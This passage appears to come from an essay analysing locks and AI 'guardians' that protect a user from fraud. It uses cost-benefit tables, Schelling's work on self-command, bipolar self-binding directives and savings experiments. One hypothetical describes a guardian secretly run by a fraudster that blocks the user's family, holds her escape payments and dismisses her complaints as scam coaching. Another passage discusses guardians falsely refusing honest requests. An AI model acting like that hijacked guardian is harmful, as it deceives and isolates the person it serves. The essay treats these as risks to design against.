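False alarms like those in *LLM Wardens* do more harm if Joan can't overrule them. Whether a restriction is still worth having depends on how many unlock requests are honest and how much harm a refusal does. Let q be the share of requests that are legitimate, c the average cost of refusing one of these, and L the average loss from granting a request that a persuader is behind. Refusing every request costs q × c on average, and granting every request costs (1 − q) × L. Refusing is therefore cheaper if

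q < L / (L + c).

Suppose a fraud costs its victim $20,000 (L) and a refusal costs an honest user $1,000 (c). The guardian should refuse if fewer than about 95% of requests are legitimate. At 94%, it would turn down 94 honest requests out of every 100 to stop six frauds, and this would still cost less than approving them all. If a refusal costs an honest user as much as a fraud costs its victim, the threshold falls to 50%.

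The designer can also choose a waiting period. Suppose a one-day wait costs an honest user $20 and stops 70% of the frauds, as in the earlier example of a caller who loses contact. The average cost per request is then:

| Legitimate requests | Grant at once | One-day wait | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | $3,010 | $500 |
| 90% | $2,000 | $618 | $900 |
| 99% | $200 | $80 | $990 |
| 99.9% | $20 | $26 | $999 |

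With these invented figures, refusing is best if fewer than about 86% of requests are legitimate. Above that, the wait is best until almost all requests are legitimate. If the caller stays in touch, so that the wait stops only 11% of frauds, refusing is best until about 95% of requests are legitimate.

The same person may need different rules for different accounts. If Joan makes 20 honest requests a year to unlock her everyday account, and a persuader gets her to make one every five years, 99% of her requests are legitimate. Refusing them all would cost her about 12 times as much as making her wait. But if she makes only one honest request for her long-term savings in those five years, and the persuader gets her to make another, half the requests are fraudulent, and a lock with no override would be the best choice.

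These averages can conceal rare but very large losses. A c of $1,000 might mean that 99 refusals in 100 cost Joan almost nothing and the hundredth costs her about $100,000, because she needed the money for an operation or a flat. Schelling (1982) worried about such cases in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. Someone who had asked the state to revoke his driving licence might need to drive in an emergency, and someone who had bound himself never to smoke might learn that he was dying anyway and see no reason to abstain.

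As a remedy, Schelling imagined a contract that lets a clinic hold a patient who demands to leave, provided that someone checks why he is screaming. If he only wants a cigarette, the clinic can keep him. A guardian could likewise send Joan's appeal to someone who can check it with the hospital or the seller of the flat.

### Whose decision counts

Even if the guardian rarely makes mistakes, Joan can object that the money is hers and that she has changed her mind. The usual reply is that she chose the lock herself. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with the classic example, Homer's Ulysses, who could listen to the Sirens safely only if his crew first tied him hand and foot.

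In his 1982 lecture, Schelling used a harsher example from a film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith burns the wound closed. Ahab understands what will happen and begs them to stop. They ignore him, and he later bears them no grudge.

Schelling at first thought the sailors were obviously right, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them. Then he began to doubt that his thanks would prove anything. Once the iron is gone, a man may underrate the pain as badly as he underrated the rest of his life while facing it. Schelling concluded that he could not weigh the pain against the rest of his life for himself any more than he could for two different people, so he was only taking sides when he favored the Ahab who wants to live.

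According to Schelling, the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote *Ulysses and the Sirens*, proposed a way to choose between a person's two selves. Typically, one self plans ahead and tries to restrict the other, which thinks only about the present, so Elster treated the planner as the authentic self. This seems reasonable for a smoker who throws away his cigarettes every morning and buys more every evening.

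Elster's test works badly for Joan because a persuader can do her planning for her. After four months with a fraudulent friend, she may have a schedule of payments and a story ready for her daughter, whereas she had spent only ten minutes setting up the lock. By Elster's test, the deceived Joan would be the authentic one.

Schelling suspected that it was a mistake to search for the authentic self. He argued that both selves can be authentic, in which case the problem is how to treat them fairly.

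In one way, Joan's case is easier than Ahab's. While the first caller has her on the phone, she still wants to keep her savings safe and is only wrong about how to do it. A lock that stops the transfer serves that aim, so nobody has to choose between what she wanted before the call and what she wants during it. The choice becomes difficult if the persuader has changed her aims. Suppose he has drawn her into his church and she now wants it to have her money, whatever anyone tells her about him. A lock would then enforce her old values against her new ones, and it isn't obvious that the old ones should win just because she held them first.

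The law mostly upholds the person's present wishes. Schelling observed that in America someone can't legally bind a weight-loss clinic to keep him when he asks to leave, or write a will that he can't change. He also asked whether he could arrange for his bank to refuse his cheques whenever he failed a test of being his usual self, which is close to what Joan's guardian would do. His answer was "not easily", because he would usually have to prove some recognised mental incompetence. People can make binding promises to others, but whoever receives a promise can always release the person who made it, so a promise to oneself isn't binding.

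Schelling saw this as a gap in the law, but he wasn't sure that filling it would be wise. He favoured cautious experiments and expected a sensible legal approach to take years or generations to develop. He thought long-term restrictions were least dangerous when the government didn't have to enforce them. Joan's guardian doesn't need the government to enforce it, but it gives its maker power over her money. Keep Android Open objects to Google having similar power over people's phones.

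### Instructions for a future illness

Psychiatry has a form of self-binding that is analogous to Joan's case. During a severe episode of bipolar disorder, a person may refuse treatment they would want when well. In a self-binding directive, they tell clinicians in advance to overrule that refusal. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that the patient and a member of the treatment team sign the directive, and that the patient can't revoke it during the kind of crisis it covers. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives. German law did not at the time of the study, although it made other advance directives binding.

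*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who gave usable answers, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 were undecided and 90 were against it.

The researchers also analysed the reasons that 565 participants gave. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite change after which they no longer trusted their own decisions. Supporters often knew what involuntary treatment was like. About 36% had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of the 65 opponents.

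Support among patients in general may be lower. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, even counting carers. The question also began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement.

Survey evidence suggests that many people who like the idea of a self-binding directive would never get round to signing one. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a review of earlier research, cites two British surveys of people with bipolar disorder. About 11% and 17% had made a formal statement of the treatment they wanted, and about 10% and 6% had formally refused a treatment in advance. These documents are weaker than self-binding directives, so the figures don't show how many people would sign one.

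Forty percent of the opponents believed that their thinking when ill was still valid. One described mania as a happy and productive time, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway. Another wrote that they were still human even when mad, and had the right to make bad decisions. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and calls for an end to all involuntary treatment. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) found that supporters in the academic literature also appeal to autonomy. Both sides therefore claim to defend the patient's freedom but disagree about which of the patient's decisions expresses it.

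The supporters have two advantages over Joan. Many of them have been through several episodes, so they know how they will think during the next one and what they will wish someone had done, whereas Joan may never have met a skilled fraudster. Their directives also apply after a change that a clinician can often recognise. A deceived person can be calm, remember the date and explain exactly what she wants, so whoever assesses her mental capacity may find nothing wrong.

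### A sincere change of mind

Suppose Joan locks her savings for a year, then asks for them back after four months because she no longer wants them to sit idle. She may have read a good book about investing, or her new friend may have spent weeks persuading her. She would probably sound equally sincere in both cases.

As with waiting periods, her persistence doesn't show whether she has been deceived. Later regret is better evidence, but it comes after the money is gone, and a victim who never learns the truth may never feel regret.

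The guardian can learn more by looking at how she came to change her mind. It can check the facts she relies on and ask whether they all came from someone who would profit, and whether she would let her daughter or an independent adviser hear the argument. A good argument for an investment usually holds up under these checks, while a fraudster's story often depends on secrecy. But people sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, such as a relative who wants to control their money, so a refusal shouldn't count as proof of fraud.

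Perhaps the fairest test is to tell her whatever the persuader hid and then ask her again. If she learns that her friend has used three other names and still wants to give him the money, she may value his company more than the money. This test works even if he has changed her values, because it doesn't require her to return to the old ones. It fails if he has taught her to disbelieve everything the guardian tells her, or if the guardian hasn't found out what he is hiding.

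Any test of this kind will make some errors, so the share of honest requests and the harm done by refusing them still matter. If Joan wants to buy a garden shed, the guardian should let her have the money even if it has doubts about her reasons.

### Locks turned on their owners

Security features can lock people out of their own accounts, and thieves have used them to do this to iPhone users. They watched someone type a passcode, stole the phone and used the passcode to change the password of the owner's Apple account. Some also set a new recovery key, a long code that replaces Apple's usual ways of getting back into an account. An owner who was locked out might lose years of photographs as well as the phone.

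In 2024, Apple introduced a setting called Stolen Device Protection. Away from familiar places, a user who wants to change the account password must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass a second scan. This hinders a thief, but a persuader could still get Joan to scan her own face twice.

Her friend of four months could also persuade her to accept a guardian she can't switch off. Suppose he recommends a better guardian, which he secretly controls, and suggests a binding period of a year to make it "scam-proof". She agrees, and the new guardian blocks her daughter's messages as suspicious, holds every payment that might help her leave him, and lets his own requests through. When she complains, it tells her that scammers often coach people to complain. The features that would have made an honest guardian hard to persuade now protect him.

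The off-switch that a persuader could exploit also gives Joan a way out. Suppose the persuader's guardian pays him $2,000 a month of her money, and she sees through him after three months. If she can switch the guardian off, she loses $6,000. If she can't, and it keeps paying him until the year is over, she loses $24,000.

The reduction argument therefore also counts against restrictions that users can't lift. A persuader who can get Joan to switch off any guardian can probably also get her to accept one of his own. Even if she locked in an honest guardian before he reached her, the lock helps only if it also stops her from installing a competing one.

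Schelling similarly warned that the "wrong" self might act first and use the law to protect its own bad habits. But he thought the strongest objection was that other people may force someone to bind themselves "voluntarily". He described a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation. He also observed that refusing an employer's request for a lie-detector test looks like an admission of having something to hide.

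Locks on money could bring the same pressure. A bank might refund fraud losses only to customers who accept a binding period, or a son might look after his mother only if she accepts one. Two respondents to Gergel and colleagues' survey had related fears. One described their family as very controlling and found it daunting to be committed "forever". The other asked how anyone would know whether the person signing a directive had been "befriended" by somebody who wanted their money.

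Designers can limit the damage by restricting what a lock may do. A lock that only keeps Joan's money in her own account gives a persuader much less power than one that lets him approve her payments or choose who can contact her. She should always have access to enough money to live on and to an outsider whom the guardian can't block, so that she can still leave him.

They can also make long locks slow to start. Schelling suggested that if people often made contracts in haste, the law could require them to confirm each contract three times at set intervals. Joan could lock her savings for two days with one tap, which would help during a frightening call, but a one-year lock would start only after she had confirmed it several times over a month. This delay wouldn't stop the friend who has months to persuade her, but it would give her daughter time to ask who recommended the lock.

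### Locks that people don't want

A strong lock also doesn't help people who refuse it. Some of the best evidence comes from savings experiments, which apply to Joan only by analogy.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one but didn't allow withdrawals until a date or an amount that the client had set. Clients could withdraw early only with documents, such as a hospital bill or a death certificate. The account offered no other benefit, and 202 people (28.4%) opened one.

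After a year, savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more per person among clients who received the offer than among similar clients who didn't. The difference equaled 81% of what they had saved before. But the estimate was imprecise, significant only at the 10% level, and half of the new accounts still held just the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos, so most of the benefit came from a minority of clients.

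People who tried the lock seemed to like it. When 110 accounts reached their chosen date, the owners of 109 left the money in. Some of the people who most needed the lock also knew they needed it. Women whose survey answers suggested they would be impatient when the time came were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, although this result was also significant only at the 10% level. Fraud may be different, because people who are sure nobody could fool them, like Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, will see little reason to lock anything.

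Dupas and Robinson (2013), in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, compared a lock people could open with one they couldn't. They worked with 113 savings clubs in rural Kenya, whose members take turns receiving the money everyone pays in, and encouraged all the members to save for health products such as mosquito nets. Members of some clubs got a padlocked metal box and its key. Others got the same box, but project staff kept the key and were supposed to open the box only at the shop, once the owner had saved enough. A control group got only the encouragement. Two other groups saved through their clubs.

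| After 12 months | Box with key | Box without key |
|---|---|---|
| Had money in the box | 71% | 66% |
| Extra spending on preventive health, compared with the control group | 66–75% | 22–25%, not significant |
| Change in the chance of reaching their health goal (control group: 34%) | +14 to 15 points | −2 to −3 points, not significant |

Most people accepted the box without a key, but it helped them less than the box with a key. The difference in health spending between the two boxes could be due to chance, but the difference in how many people reached their goals probably wasn't. Dupas and Robinson think the box without a key helped less because people couldn't use the money in an emergency. After six months, the average amount in the boxes still in use was about twice as high for people with a key, although the median was the same. Joan might similarly accept a lock but put only $10,000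 of her $180,000 behind it.

Some people did want the stricter box. When the researchers offered the key to people who still had this box after six months, 75% refused it. The stricter box also seemed to help people who gave money to friends and relatives without asking for any themselves. They spent about 250 to 280 shillings (roughly $3.50) more on preventive health than similar people in the control group. So a lock may be worth the inconvenience for people who often get asked for money.

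No single design is likely to suit everyone. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that studies poverty, reached the same conclusion from twelve randomised evaluations of such savings products. Suppose 30 of 100 people would accept a binding lock that prevents 90% of their fraud losses, and 70 would accept a one-day wait that prevents 40%. If everyone has the same amount at risk, the lock prevents 27% of the total losses and the wait prevents 28%. If the bank offers both, and 30 people choose the lock while another 40 choose the wait, the two together prevent 43%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a bank should consider both how many people would accept a lock and how well it protects those who use it.

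The savings experiments are weaker evidence about which lock would work against a fraudster. The savers faced temptation, emergencies and pressure from relatives who needed money, but nobody was lying to them about thieves or studying the lock to find a way around it. According to Dupas and Robinson, the box with a key worked largely because people came to think of the money in it as reserved for health and left it alone. Joan may think of her savings as reserved for her old age, but the caller has told her that moving them is the only way to keep them, and if she had the key, he would ask her to open the box.
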